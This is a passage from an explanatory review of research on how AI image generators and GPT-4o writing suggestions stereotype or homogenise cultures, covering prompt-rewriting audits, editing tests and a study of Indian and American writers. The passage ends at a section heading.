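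Imagen 4 produced an image for every prompt, while DALL-E 3 blocked 152 prompts and GPT-Image-1.5 blocked 105. Almost all the prompts DALL-E 3 blocked were political. It blocked 72% of political prompts for mainland China, 66% for Taiwan and 50% for Russia, compared with less than 17% for the English-speaking places.

OpenAI and Google have since retired all three audited systems or set dates for shutting them down. OpenAI's *Deprecations* page lists May 12, 2026 as the date DALL-E 3 left its developer service and December 1, 2026 as the shutdown date for GPT-Image-1.5. Google's *Migrate from Imagen to a Gemini Image model ("Nano Banana")* lists a shutdown date as early as August 17, 2026 for all Imagen models. The audit's exact scores may not apply to the replacements, but at least one of them still revises prompts. OpenAI's documentation describes the same automatic step for GPT-Image-2.

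### The unmarked default

Linguists call a category unmarked when people treat it as normal and don't bother to label it. A speaker who says "male nurse" for a man but only "nurse" for a woman treats female nurses as the unmarked case. Urman and colleagues apply this idea to places. The rewritten prompt for "a living room" shows what the system treats as normal, and they measure how far the rewritten prompt for "a living room in Italy" departs from it:

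markedness = 1 − cos(rewritten prompt without a place, rewritten prompt with the place)

An encoder converts both texts into embeddings. If their cosine similarity is 0.75, the markedness is 0.25. The score for a place is the average markedness over all its prompts.

The United States had the lowest score in all three systems, between 0.21 and 0.31. The United Kingdom had the next lowest, at 0.24 to 0.35, followed by Germany and then a wide range of European and East Asian places. Scores for the Middle East and North Africa were among the highest. Finland, with prompts in Finnish, had the highest score, reaching 0.47 with DALL-E 3.

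A living room in Finland ought to differ from one in Texas, so a high score isn't a fault in itself. The unevenness of the scores matters more. Adding "in the United States" changed the description least, so of all the places tested, the systems' default was closest to an American setting. This is a weaker claim than saying the default is American, and it better fits the mixed family in DALL-E 3's picnic.

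Some of the unevenness may come from language rather than place. The baseline was in English, as were the prompts for the United States, the United Kingdom and Australia, and one of the two sets for India. The other prompts differed from the baseline in language as well as place. GPT-Image-1.5 returned 52.6% of its rewritten prompts in languages other than English, and Urman and colleagues used machine translation to turn these back into English. The translation left traces, such as "henkil", a fragment of the Finnish word for "person", among the most distinctive words for Finland. But it can't explain Finland's high score with DALL-E 3, which always returned English. Liu and Shu found that length distorts many embedding comparisons, but here the length of a rewritten prompt accounted for less than 0.1% of the variation in markedness.

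### The same words for every subject

Markedness can't distinguish a description full of varied local detail from one that repeats the same cliché. Urman and colleagues therefore collected the words that each system added to the prompts, leaving out the names of countries, cities and landmarks. They scored each word with TF-IDF, a measure that is high when a word is common for one place and rare for the others. A word counted as distinctive if its score was in the top quarter for that system. Flattening combines two fractions:

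prevalence = distinctive added words / all different added words

spread = prompts that gained at least one of the place's ten most distinctive words / all prompts

flattening = (prevalence + spread) / 2

Suppose a system adds 1,000 different words to the prompts for one country, and 180 of them are distinctive, so prevalence is 0.18. If at least one of the top ten words appears in 258 of the 280 prompts, spread is 0.92, and the flattening score is (0.18 + 0.92) / 2 = 0.55. Spread is high because the same few words appear whether the subject is a wedding, a police station or an advert.

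Swiss and Nordic places scored highest. Finland scored 0.55 with Swedish prompts in GPT-Image-1.5, and Switzerland scored above 0.48 in every system with each of its three prompt languages. Only 15% to 22% of the words added for these places were distinctive, but the top ten distinctive words covered 77% to 96% of the prompts. The United States, Germany and Romania had the lowest average scores.

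The five most distinctive words for several places show what the systems added:

| Place | DALL-E 3 | GPT-Image-1.5 | Imagen 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Egypt | pyramid, palm, sphinx, desert, galabeya | pyramid, palm, arab, desert, mosque | pyramid, koshary, palm, feluccas, galabeyas |
| Mexico | cactus, mariachi, sombrero, papel, picado | picado, papel, talavera, mural, tacos | papel, picado, mariachi, colonial, talavera |
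| Saudi Arabia | desert, abaya, thobe, dune, shemagh | arab, desert, thobe, palm, ghutra | ghutra, thobe, thobes, abayas, desert |
| Finland (in Finnish) | winter, snow, lake, northern, pine | nordic, snowy, winter, snow, pine | pine, nordic, snow, birch, lake |
| United States | skyscraper, suburban, eagle, lawn, picket | suburban, porch, autumn, overhead, candid | cab, suburban, brownstone, skyscraper, oak |

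Many of the words name clothes. A galabeya and a thobe are long robes, an abaya is a woman's cloak, and a shemagh and a ghutra are headcloths. Feluccas are sailing boats, and koshary is a dish of rice, lentils and pasta. Papel picado is cut-paper bunting, and talavera is painted pottery.

Naming a place thus tends to bring in local clichés rather than Western content. For "a person doing sports in Egypt", DALL-E 3's language model described a runner beside the Nile, with pyramids in the background. Urman and colleagues read the twenty most distinctive words for each place and judged for themselves which were stereotypical. "Pyramid" and "sombrero" are easy to classify as stereotypes, but koshary is an everyday Egyptian meal that Egyptians might welcome in some pictures. The systems also differed, with "sombrero" among the ten most distinctive words for Mexico in DALL-E 3 and Imagen 4 but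 not in GPT-Image-1.5.

### Why Switzerland and Finland score so high

Whether a place is Western or English-speaking doesn't predict its ranking well, although Urman and colleagues summarise their audit as showing that rewriting flattens non-Western and non-Anglophone places. Switzerland and Finland, both wealthy Western countries, and English-speaking Australia each have a few distinctive words that appear with almost every subject. China, Romania and Ukraine have more distinctive words, but these appear mainly where they suit the subject. A better explanation may be how strongly outsiders associate a place with one kind of scenery. Snow and mountains can go behind nearly any subject, while borscht, one of Ukraine's distinctive words, mostly suits pictures of meals.

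The formula also affects the ranking. Urman and colleagues write that only high prevalence together with high spread indicates flattening, and that they chose an ordinary average to penalise lopsided scores. An ordinary average doesn't penalise them, but a geometric mean, the square root of the two numbers multiplied together, would. It lowers the invented country above from 0.55 to 0.41. A second country with a prevalence of 0.40 and a spread of 0.60 would only drop from 0.50 to 0.49, and would become the more flattened of the two. Switzerland and Finland have the first country's lopsided pattern, so their places at the top depend partly on the choice of average.

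Even a correct ranking would not measure harm, because the score is based on how often words recur, not on what they imply. Pine trees in every Finnish office make pictures dull and inaccurate, as do pyramids behind every Egyptian, but the pyramids also repeat outsiders' old habit of treating Egypt as a country of the distant past. The high Swiss and Nordic scores are good evidence that rewriting reduces Western countries to a few stock details too, but they don't show that it harms Finns more than it harms Egyptians.

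### Does the rewriting change the pictures?

An image generator might draw the same clichés from the user's original words, in which case rewriting would make little difference. To check, Urman and colleagues used two image models with no rewriting step, SDXL Lightning and Flux 2 Dev. Each model drew from the original prompts and from the versions that GPT-Image's language model had rewritten, with all other settings unchanged. This test covered only the United States, the United Kingdom, Australia and India, all in English. Another model, Qwen2.5-VL, described every picture in words, and the researchers measured how far each description was from the description of the matching picture with no place named. The table gives the median distance before and after rewriting:

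| Place | SDXL | Flux 2 |
|---|---|---|
| United States | 0.601 → 0.647 | 0.529 → 0.627 |
| United Kingdom | 0.647 → 0.708 | 0.588 → 0.698 |
| Australia | 0.691 → 0.707 | 0.583 → 0.660 |
| India | 0.775 → 0.780 | 0.692 → 0.743 |

The increase was statistically significant in every case except India with SDXL. Since the same model drew both versions of each picture, rewriting must have caused the change. But the distance grew for the United States as well, and in both models it grew least for India, the only non-Western country in the test. Adding detail of any kind might increase the distance.

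The descriptions give clearer evidence of stereotyping. With Flux 2, the word "union", from the Union Jack, appeared in 12% of descriptions of British pictures before rewriting and 40% after it. Rain went from none to 9%. In the Australian pictures, "desert" went from none to 14%. Across the four countries, 13 to 15 words per model became significantly more common and only one or two became rarer. Flattening rose too, by 52% for the United Kingdom with Flux 2 but by only 1% for the United States and 2% for India. (The published scores for this test go as high as 1.29, which an average of two fractions can't reach, so they are apparently sums. The percentages are the same either way.)

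India was a partial exception because the image models already drew clichés without rewriting. Flux 2 drew bindis, dhotis and curry from the original prompts, and rewriting added marigolds, rangoli (patterns made on the floor with coloured powder) and the Taj Mahal. Bare feet and unpaved ground distinguished SDXL's original pictures of India, but after rewriting, "unpaved" fell from 7% of the descriptions to none. Dirt roads and bare feet are a familiar stereotype of India, so rewriting seems to have replaced an image of poverty with one of festivals, though Urman and colleagues interpret the change as specific cultural markers replacing generic ones.

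A smaller follow-up applied the test to Switzerland. The researchers compared pictures from three versions of each prompt: one in German, French or Italian, one in English with "in Switzerland" added, and a rewritten version of the English one. Rewriting introduced fondue, watchtowers and lederhosen, though lederhosen are more typical of Bavaria and Austria. Translation alone introduced miscellaneous words such as "billboard" and "stovetop". This suggests the effect isn't limited to English-speaking places, though nobody has run the same test for Egypt, Mexico or Saudi Arabia.

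The test also used a single, small rewriting model. The wider audit covers two companies, OpenAI and Google, and its only pairings for Latin America and sub-Saharan Africa are Mexico and Cameroon. The model that described the pictures may also be biased, for example by detecting a flag more readily than a regional style of roof. Urman and colleagues found no invented cultural details in what they call an informal check of 150 pictures and their descriptions.

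In commercial systems too, rewriting accounts for only some of the clichés. Of the most distinctive words in descriptions of the pictures, an average of 33% (GPT-Image-1.5) to 46% (Imagen 4) were also among the most distinctive words in the rewritten prompts. The rest probably came mostly from the image generators.

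## What image generators draw, and what happens when the image is edited

Even without prompt revision, what an image generator draws depends partly on whether the prompt names a culture. Researchers have tested prompts with and without a named culture, as well as repeated edits to images, but mostly on models that newer ones have since surpassed.

### When the prompt names no culture

In *Exposing Blindspots*, Seo, Choi and colleagues gave five image generators English prompts such as "Traditional house in Kenya, photorealistic". The prompts covered 36 subjects, including landmarks, snacks, farmers, and brides and grooms, in China, India, Kenya, Korea, Nigeria and the United States. Some asked for a traditional version, some for a modern one, and some named no era. Another set of prompts named no country, and the researchers checked which country's pictures the resulting images most resembled.

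They converted every picture into an embedding, grouped similar pictures, and compared how each country's pictures were distributed across the groups. A score of 1 means two sets of pictures fall into the groups in the same proportions. Pictures from prompts that named no country scored 0.892 with the American ones, the highest score for any pair. China and Korea scored 0.888, and Kenya and Nigeria 0.864. The margins of error overlap, so the exact order means little, but removing "in the United States" from a prompt changed the pictures about as little as replacing China with Korea.

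In all five models, pictures from prompts that named no country leaned modern, like the American ones, while pictures of the other countries mostly leaned neither way. Someone who asks for a farmer without naming a country is therefore likely to get a modern, American-looking one. As with language models, the developer's nationality doesn't explain this default, since at least three of the five models are Chinese. The prompts were all in English, which may matter more.

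*Back to the Communities* (Kiden, Peter and colleagues, 2025) reports a similar default in three online workshops with 34 people from countries including Bangladesh, Kenya, Mexico and Tunisia. Groups of participants made pictures with Google's Gemini in March and April 2025. A request for a "standard breakfast" almost always produced bacon and eggs, and getting a picture of a breakfast from north-east India took several attempts. Most participants considered this a problem. Some accepted that a vague request needs some default, but objected to it always being Western.

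The participants also disagreed about what a fair picture would look like. Asked for children engaging with technology, the generator drew them in what looked like a museum. Adding "African" to the prompt, and then "in a Congolese village", produced more orderly groups. A South African participant thought the village scene reflected daily life in rural Africa. A British participant found the African children "very regimented" and thought the contrast with the first picture itself conveyed a message.

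### When the prompt names a culture

A prompt that names a culture still leaves most of the scene to the generator. In *CULTURALFRAMES*, Nayak, Bhatia and colleagues (2025) tested how four generators fill in what the user leaves out. They chose ten countries: Brazil, Canada, Chile, China, Germany, India, Iran, Japan, Poland and South Africa. For each, they took statements about local customs from the Cultural Atlas, an educational resource, and had a language model turn them into short prompts about greetings, etiquette, family, religion and important dates. People who knew the culture checked the prompts, and 983 remained.

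The four generators, OpenAI's GPT-Image, Google's Imagen 3, Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large and FLUX.1 dev, produced 3,637 pictures in total. Imagen 3 blocked 290 of the prompts, mainly because of its rules against depicting children, which limits its use for pictures of family life.

Three annotators judged each picture, all nationals of the relevant country who had spent most of their childhood there. They scored a picture 1 if it matched the prompt completely, 0.5 if it matched partly and 0 if it didn't match. For any score below 1, they said whether the picture had missed an explicit expectation, which is stated in the prompt, or an implicit one, which a person from the culture would assume without being told.

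One prompt was "a bride and groom exchanging vows at their Hindu wedding". Suppose a generator draws a woman in a red sari and a man in an embroidered coat, smiling at each other under an arch of flowers. The picture fits every word of the prompt, but it shows a Western idea of vows, with two people facing each other, in Indian dress. At many Hindu weddings, the couple make their vows while taking seven steps by a sacred fire, as a priest recites. Nayak and colleagues note that generators often leave out the fire or the priest. Artists also describe this kind of misreading, in which the image matches the prompt but misses what the user meant. An explicit failure, such as a picture with no groom, would be much easier to spot.

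Annotators gave less than full marks 44% of the time. The table shows what they objected to:

| What the picture missed | Share of imperfect ratings | Share of all ratings |
|---|---|---|
| Explicit expectations only | 50% | 22% |
| Implicit expectations only | 31% | 14% |
| Both | 18% | 8% |

In about one rating in seven, then, the picture contained everything the prompt asked for and still missed something the annotator expected. (Nayak and colleagues emphasise figures of 68% for explicit failures and 49% for implicit ones. These are shares of the imperfect ratings, and both include the cases where a picture failed in both ways.)

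The generators differed a good deal in how well their pictures matched the prompt. GPT-Image averaged 0.85, Imagen 3 0.79, Stable Diffusion 0.66 and FLUX.1 0.63. Annotators flagged stereotypes in 10% to 16% of each generator's pictures, but each annotator saw only one picture per generator for a prompt, which makes repetition hard to notice. Annotators also often disagreed. Their agreement on prompt matching was only 0.32, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement, so the averages are more trustworthy than any single judgment.

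Annotators from Canada, Poland, Germany and Brazil complained mostly about explicit details, while those from Japan and Iran complained mostly about implicit ones, such as missing rituals or clothing. The generators may be worse at depicting the unstated parts of Japanese and Iranian life. But different people judged each country's pictures, so the Japanese and Iranian annotators may also have looked harder for implicit details.

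The annotators' comments also show that the images fail in different ways for different countries. For Asian countries, annotators often mentioned stereotypes and misrepresented religious practices. For South Africa, the only African country in the study, they described generic or Westernised scenes. Canadians said Indigenous people were missing, and Europeans and South Americans struggled to find anything specific to their own country. A language model grouped and summarised the comments, so these patterns are a rough guide.

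A fuller prompt can supply some of what is missing. Nayak and colleagues took the 20 lowest-scoring prompts for each country and had a language model add objects, family roles and details of the setting. An automatic score for FLUX.1's pictures then rose from 7.3 to 8.4. The worst cases would probably have improved somewhat if redrawn from the same prompts, and the score agrees only loosely with human judgments. Still, the same rewriting step that adds stereotypes, such as pyramids behind an Egyptian runner, could also add missing details, such as a fire in front of a Hindu couple.

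Better prompts help less when the generator has learned little about a group. A participant from Myanmar told Kiden and colleagues about giving almost every AI platform accurate descriptions of Rohingya culture and getting pictures in which the faces and objects looked very different. This is the plainest form of cultural erasure, because no version of the culture appears.

### The same clothes for every activity

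In *Documenting Patterns of Exoticism of Marginalized Populations within Text-to-Image Generators*, Ghosh, Gautam and colleagues (2025) examined whether cultural details persist when they no longer suit the scene. Their work is part of a growing body of research on harms outside the West, in which they include an early community study of image generators in South Asia by Rida Qadri and others (2023).

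Ghosh and colleagues had Stable Diffusion draw people from 16 countries cooking, hiking, shopping, working, playing sports or staying at home, with 25 pictures per prompt. They used cosine similarity to compare, for example, pictures for "Person from Egypt cooking" with pictures for "Person from Egypt". A high similarity means the activity changed the picture very little.

The average was 0.40 for the United States, the United Kingdom and Australia, and 0.74 for 13 countries in Asia, Africa, Oceania and Latin America. Colombia had the lowest score of the 13, at 0.63, which was still well above the 0.42 for the United Kingdom and Australia. Papua New Guinea scored 0.88 because most of the people in its images were shirtless and wore face paint, whatever they were doing. The images showed Egyptians wearing the pharaohs' striped headcloth on aeroplanes and Mexicans wearing sombreros at home,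 while British and American people wore aprons to cook and white clothes to play tennis.

The similarity score compares whole pictures, so it also reflects backgrounds and poses, but the researchers found the same pattern in the clothing when they looked through the pictures. This is clear flattening, and it also affects groups within Western countries. Indigenous Americans appeared in feathered headgear at work and at home, even when the prompt asked for people wearing caps.

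### Flags for some countries, costumes for others

In *Orientalism* (1978), the literary scholar Edward Said argued that Western writers and artists had portrayed the East as exotic and stuck in the past, in contrast to the West. *Visual Orientalism in the AI Era* (Zhao and Liu, 2025) looked for the same contrast in 396 pictures from GPT-Image-1, Midjourney and Nano Banana. In September or October 2025, each generator drew one picture for every combination of 12 countries and 11 subjects, such as women, students, festivals and cities.

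Four AI models that can interpret pictures counted political symbols, such as government buildings, and cultural symbols, such as ethnic clothing. They also rated the prominence of any flag from 0 to 4 and how modern the scene looked from 1 to 5, and recorded whether it showed state authority. Two human experts checked 67 of the pictures and largely agreed with the models. Zhao and Liu then combined the ratings:

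political index = 0.4 × (flag / 4) + 0.3 × (state authority, 0 or 1) + 0.3 × (political symbols / highest count)

cultural index = 0.4 × (cultural symbols / highest count) + 0.3 × (1 − modernity / 5) + 0.3 × (1 − flag / 4)

overall score = political index − cultural index

The five Western countries averaged 2.9 cultural symbols per picture and the seven others averaged 4.0. But the overall scores didn't divide neatly between West and East. Only the United States (+0.17) and the United Kingdom (+0.02) scored above zero. Australia scored −0.24, France −0.44, Russia −0.45, South Korea −0.48, Germany −0.49 and Japan −0.58. Zhao and Liu conclude that a contrast between English-speaking core countries and everyone else has replaced the old one between West and East.

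That conclusion depends heavily on flags. A prominent flag raises the political index and lowers the cultural one, so it can change the overall score by 0.7. Going by the published averages, flags account for about half of the gap between the United States and Germany.

Americans also display their flag more in daily life than Germans do, so the flags may be accurate or a cliché about America. Zhao and Liu defined the "English-speaking core" after seeing the results, which put only two countries in it and left Australia out. Some of their statistics also conflict. The festival test, for example, implies 144 pictures, but the design contains only 36. The country averages are safer to rely on, and they support the narrower conclusion that these generators gave France and Germany much the same folkloric treatment as Russia and South Korea.

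### The language of the prompt

Most of these studies used English prompts. Holtermann, Schneider and Lauscher (2026), in *SoS*, tested what happens when the language of a prompt and the culture it names point in different directions, as when someone asks in Finnish for a photo of a German person. They combined 171 cultural identities with 14 languages, had native speakers translate the prompts, and gave them to seven generators with downloadable weights. Their score compares each picture with two averages:

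score = cos(picture, average picture for the culture named) − cos(picture, average picture for the prompt's language)

A negative score means the picture looks more like the typical result for that language than the typical result for that culture. Six of the seven generators had small negative averages, from −0.007 to −0.048. The score matched the majority view of three human annotators 74% of the time.

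Stable Diffusion drew trees in more than 68% of the pictures from Finnish prompts, often as snowy forests, although those prompts named people from all over the world. Saris appeared in pictures from Hindi prompts. Some effects of the prompt language had no obvious link to culture, such as the blood in about a quarter of Kandinsky 2.1's pictures from Chinese prompts.

The exception, AltDiffusion, was built for several languages. It mostly followed the culture named in the prompt, but not when the prompt was in Hindi, Amharic or Finnish, which were missing from its training. A generator that handles a language poorly may detect little more than which language it is, and draw whatever it associates with that language. A Hindi speaker who asks for a picture of a German then gets something more Indian than requested. This gives them less control over the picture than an English speaker has, though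 it isn't Westernisation.

Commercial systems may avoid the problem by translating prompts. In the audit by Urman and colleagues, DALL-E 3 and Imagen 4 returned every revised prompt in English, so the image generator probably never received the prompt in the user's own language.

### Editing a picture toward a culture

A user who gets a generic picture can ask an editing model to change it. Seo and colleagues gave five such models a picture and an instruction to make it represent, for example, a modern dessert in Korea. They then fed each result back with the same instruction, for five edits in all. People from the relevant country rated the original and the first, third and fifth edits from 1 to 5 for image quality and cultural representation. The human score is the average of the two ratings.

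The researchers also calculated CLIPScore, a standard automatic measure of how closely a picture's embedding matches the embedding of its prompt. The extended version of *Exposing Blindspots* (2025) lists the changes for every model and country. Averaged over the five models, they come to:

| Country | Change in CLIPScore | Change in human score |
|---|---|---|
| China | −0.4% | −50% |
| India | +0.5% | −20% |
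| Kenya | +0.4% | −17% |
| Korea | +0.6% | −47% |
| Nigeria | +1.6% | −55% |
| United States | +1.0% | −54% |

CLIPScore barely changed, while the human score fell by about half in four of the six countries. A developer who relied on the automatic score would have missed the drop. One likely reason is that a few obvious cues are enough for a picture to match a country's name, even if the picture is distorted. Nayak and colleagues also found CLIPScore a poor guide to how people judge cultural pictures.

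Seo and colleagues interpret the fall in scores as a loss of cultural detail, but scores fell as much for American pictures as for Nigerian ones, and least for Indian and Kenyan ones. Repeated editing therefore seems to damage pictures in general. The human score averages image quality with cultural representation, so it can't show how much of the loss is cultural. Only 17 people rated the pictures, two or three per country, so differences between countries may partly reflect the raters. The test is also harsher than ordinary use, since few people would give the same instruction five times.

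Stable Diffusion 3.5 hardly declined, losing about 3%, according to the extended version's table, although a passage in the text describes FLUX.1 as the most robust.

The researchers built an alternative scoring method that looks up the subject on Wikipedia and has an AI model answer yes-or-no questions about the picture. It matched people's choice of the best of four versions 74% of the time and the worst 84% of the time. Both rates are far better than chance, but people tended to prefer the unedited picture, so always choosing the original might also do well.

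### Surface cues instead of real changes

In another test, Seo and colleagues asked for a whole scene in a different national style, with instructions such as "Transform this image into the Korean style." Qwen-Image-Edit often changed the colours or added a national symbol but left the clothes, buildings and signs mostly unchanged. When the target was an African or Asian country, the people usually kept their original skin tone. Pictures for countries other than the United States often turned into drawings or paintings, while American versions stayed photographic.

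The researchers judged these pictures by eye, and the instruction is ambiguous. "Korean style" could reasonably mean a style of painting, and many users would want an editor to keep a person's face and skin as they are. But the ambiguity doesn't explain why "American style" should mean a photograph. That difference is consistent with the models treating America as the default and other countries as decoration.

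A third test began with a plain green mannequin and added a background, local writing, food, clothes and accessories, one after another. Quality fell as the changes accumulated. The writing often came out as gibberish, and accessories received the lowest quality ratings. FLUX.1 Kontext made better-looking pictures, and Qwen-Image-Edit followed the instructions for food and clothes more closely, but neither was dependable for a particular piece of jewellery.

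### When captions and pictures feed each other

In some automated workflows, one model makes a picture, another describes it, and the description becomes the next prompt. In *Autonomous language-image generation loops converge to generic visual motifs* (*Patterns*, 2025), Hintze, Proschinger Åström and Schossau ran such a loop between the image generator Stable Diffusion XL and LLaVA, a model that describes pictures. They used 100 varied starting prompts at seven levels of randomness, for a total of 700 runs of 100 rounds each.

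One run began with a prime minister studying documents about a fragile peace deal, moved on to people reading in a library, and ended with a luxurious red room that looked empty. Across all the runs, the final descriptions fell into 12 groups, including stormy lighthouses, Gothic cathedrals, palatial interiors, city streets at night and rural villages. Hintze and colleagues call the result "visual elevator music", and increasing the randomness didn't prevent it.

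The number 12 is approximate, because the clustering method found more groups when the researchers analysed each level of randomness separately. The convergence also appeared with other pairings of four generators and four describing models. The choice of describing model explained about 14% of the variation in how much the content changed from round to round, while the choice of image generator explained only 0.2%. This makes sense, since the generator doesn't receive any information that the description leaves out.

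According to Scimex's press summary *Asked to generate diverse pictures, describe them, then reproduce them*, Hintze attributes much of the pattern to what people photograph. In longer runs of up to 1,000 rounds, the pictures sometimes switched suddenly from one generic motif to another. A similar drift occurred in experiments by the psychologist Frederic Bartlett, where stories passed from person to person gradually came to fit what the tellers already expected.

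The loop is good evidence of homogenisation but not of Westernisation. The researchers didn't measure culture, and although Gothic cathedrals are European in origin, sports scenes and city lights could come from almost anywhere. No person took part in the loop, so it doesn't show what happens when a user looks at each picture and raises objections.

### Newer models

Image generators have improved a great deal since most of these tests. In *Qwen-Image-Bench* (2026), professional annotators scored 18 models from 1 to 10 on criteria including general quality and following prompts. Qwen-Image, one of the generators in *Exposing Blindspots*, averaged 2.7, and GPT Image 1 averaged 5.3. The highest averages were 9.1 for GPT Image 2 and 8.7 for Nano Banana 2.0. Hintze and colleagues used even older generators, including Stable Diffusion XL, and most of the generators in the language study are also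 older.

These scores don't measure cultural accuracy, but they suggest which findings are most out of date. Better models should produce less gibberish writing and leave out fewer objects, since these are general faults. Failures to meet implicit expectations, which users leave unsaid, may be harder to fix. In the test by Nayak and colleagues, GPT-Image made the fewest errors, split about evenly between explicit and implicit, while the weaker models' errors were mostly explicit. As generators get better at following prompts, implicit errors may make up a larger share of the total.

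The most recent test, *Whose Values Are Generated?* (Lyu, Yao and colleagues, 2026), covers six newer systems, including FLUX.2, HiDream-O1 and Ideogram 4.0. It examines the values that pictures convey, using 960 social situations that can be drawn in several ways. Asked for a teacher and students communicating in a classroom, for example, a system could draw students raising their hands for permission to speak, which suggests hierarchy, or a teacher leaning in to listen, which suggests equality. Three AI models looked for such evidence in each picture and voted. Their decisions agreed with human reviewers 84% of the time on a sample of 60 pictures.

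All six systems produced pictures that leaned the same way on the Dutch psychologist Geert Hofstede's six scales. The pictures tended towards equality over hierarchy, the individual over the group, quality of life over achievement, the long term over the short term, caution over uncertainty, and enjoyment over restraint. Switching the prompts from English to Chinese reversed none of these tendencies. Setting the scene in China instead of the United States changed the strength of some but mostly left their direction unchanged. Tests with Hindi and Thai on three commercial systems gave similar results.

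This is compatible with the snowy forests that Holtermann and colleagues found, because a picture's scenery and clothes can change without changing how the people in it treat one another. It suggests that naming a country may change the look of a scene more than its social assumptions. At least three of the six systems ran with prompt revision switched on, so the assumptions may come from the prompt revision, the image generator or both.

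The shared values are only partly American. Equality, individualism and enjoyment fit Hofstede's profile of the United States, but he also scores Americans as favoring achievement over quality of life and as fairly relaxed about uncertainty. The combination may come as much from cheerful, orderly stock photography as from any one country, though Lyu and colleagues did not test its source.

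## What inline suggestions do to the writing of Indians and Americans

An inline suggestion is text that an AI proposes while a person is typing. The writer can accept it with a keystroke or ignore it by typing on. Agarwal and colleagues ran the most direct test of whether such suggestions make people's writing more Western even though writers can ignore them. The two Diwali essays described earlier come from that experiment.

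### Native and non-native writers

Earlier research on suggestions compared native and non-native English speakers. Buschek, Zürn and Eiband (2021), in *The Impact of Multiple Parallel Phrase Suggestions on Email Input and Composition*, had 156 people write emails with no suggestions or with one, three or six suggested phrases at a time. The phrases came from GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, further trained on 236,206 emails from the energy company Enron. Seeing several phrases at once gave people ideas but slowed them down. Non-native speakers benefited more than native speakers from seeing more phrases.

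In a pilot study, 30 people wrote emails averaging 49 words, about 15 of which came from suggestions. Twelve participants said the suggestions gave them ideas about what to write. Buschek and colleagues also describe an experiment in which people writing restaurant reviews treated single suggested words as predictions of what they were typing, but treated longer phrases as ideas for content and wording. Writers looking for ideas may well adopt a suggestion's content along with its wording.

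Agarwal and colleagues call this comparison coarse because it sorts people by language ability without controlling for culture. But their own experiment compares Americans with Indians, most of whom are not native English speakers, so a difference between the groups could come from culture, language or both.

### The writers and their tasks

Agarwal and colleagues recruited 60 Indians and 58 Americans through Prolific, a website for paid research studies. They paid each participant $2 and kept only people who had always lived in their country of birth. They randomly assigned 36 Indians and 29 Americans to get AI suggestions, and 24 Indians and 29 Americans to get none.

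Everyone wrote four short texts in English, each at least 50 words long. The topics came from the "cultural onion", a model by Geert Hofstede that puts a culture's visible habits in the outer layers and its values at the core:

| Layer | What it contains | Task |
|---|---|---|
| Symbols | Objects and words with a shared meaning, such as clothes and dishes | Describe your favourite food and why you like it |
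| Heroes | Real or fictional people whom members of the culture admire | Describe your favourite celebrity or public figure |
| Rituals | Shared activities, such as festivals and greetings | Describe your favourite festival or holiday and how you celebrate it |
| Values | Preferences so familiar that people may not notice them | Email your boss to ask for two weeks' leave, with a reason |

Unlike the first three tasks, the email doesn't invite people to mention things from their own culture, so any difference between Indian and American emails is more likely to reflect manners, such as how to address a superior.

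The suggestions came from GPT-4o, OpenAI's latest model at the time. When a participant paused for a tenth of a second, the program requested up to ten words from the model, which appeared in grey about half a second later. Participants could press Tab to accept them, and then had to type at least one character before another suggestion appeared. They couldn't paste in text. The program gave the model the topic but not the writer's country.

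Indians who take surveys in English on an international website may be closer to American culture than most Indians. The researchers checked this with a questionnaire on ten values, and the Indian and American participants differed on eight, including tradition, conformity and power. The Indian participants were still unusual, since 85% had a university degree.

### How much of the text came from the AI

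The participants saw 12,015 suggestions and accepted 1,476, or about 12%. They often ignored a suggestion and kept typing, and more than two-thirds of the rejected suggestions were on the screen for less than half a second. The acceptance rate rose from 9% in the first third of a task to 16% in the last third, perhaps because the model had more text to work from.

Participants accepted fewer than six suggestions per text, but a few ten-word phrases make up much of a 50-word essay. On average, AI wrote 53% of the characters in Indians' texts and 42% in Americans', a statistically significant difference.

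Agarwal and colleagues also report that Indians changed the suggestions more often than Americans did, and infer that the suggestions suited Indians less well. Indians modified or deleted at least one accepted suggestion in 63.5% of their texts, and Americans in 59.4%. The researchers compared the two figures by bootstrapping. They drew 100 random samples from the existing texts, calculated both percentages in each sample, and ran a t-test on the two sets of 100 percentages. The difference was highly significant, with a large effect size (d = 0.91).

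This test can't support the claim because its result depends on how many bootstrap samples the researchers chose to draw. Drawing 1,000 samples instead of 100 would raise the t-value from 6.5 to about 20 without any new participants. The spread of the bootstrapped percentages shows how uncertain each one is. That spread is between four and five points for each nationality, so the difference of 4.1 points has a standard error of about six, and the data are compatible with no difference. Indians also accepted more suggestions, which gave them more chances to change one.

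### Time saved and benefit per suggestion

AI suggestions cut the average time Indians took to write a text by 35%, from 278 seconds to 180. They cut Americans' time by 30%, and the difference between the two reductions was not statistically significant.

The claim that Americans benefited more comes from a different measure, writing speed divided by the number of accepted suggestions, on which Indians scored significantly lower. The researchers left out texts with more than seven accepted suggestions because few Americans accepted that many and each extra suggestion probably helps less.

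Even with that limit, the measure gives lower scores to people who accept more suggestions. Suppose two people each write 60 words in 150 seconds, or 0.4 words per second. The measure divides that speed by the number of suggestions accepted, so the person who accepts four scores 0.10 and the person who accepts five scores 0.08. The speed also includes words typed by hand, so a fast typist scores well however little the AI helped. Indians did accept more suggestions for a similar saving in time, as Agarwal and colleagues say. But accepting one more takes only a press of the Tab key and a moment's reading, so the difference is weak evidence that the tool serves Indians worse.

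### Similarity between Indian and American texts

To measure homogenisation, the researchers compared the embeddings of texts on the same topic. The average cosine similarity between Indian and American texts was 0.48 when neither group used AI and 0.54 when both did. Texts in all four groups had similar lengths, so the length distortion that Liu and Shu describe is unlikely to explain the rise.

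The next table gives the increase in similarity for each comparison as an effect size. The baseline is always the similarity between the same nationalities when nobody used AI.

| Texts compared | Effect size (d) |
|---|---|
| Indians with AI and other Indians with AI | 0.26 |
| Americans with AI and other Americans with AI | 0.33 |
| Indians with AI and Americans with AI | 0.44 |
| Indians with AI and Americans without | 0.22 |
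| Americans with AI and Indians without | 0.12 |

Inline suggestions made writing more alike within each country, by a statistically similar amount in both. They increased the similarity between Indian and American writing by more, which suggests that they reduced national differences in writing as well as individual ones.

Agarwal and colleagues report p-values below 0.001 for these increases, meaning that chance alone would produce increases this large less than once in a thousand experiments. Those values are too small, because the comparison between the countries treats 6,960 similarity scores from only 118 people as independent. Every Indian text written without AI contributes to 29 of these scores, so one unusual text shifts all 29.

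A sounder method would randomly shuffle the labels marking who had used AI many times and check how often an increase this large appeared. The rise from 0.48 to 0.54 would probably pass this test, but the smaller differences might not.

### Which group moved

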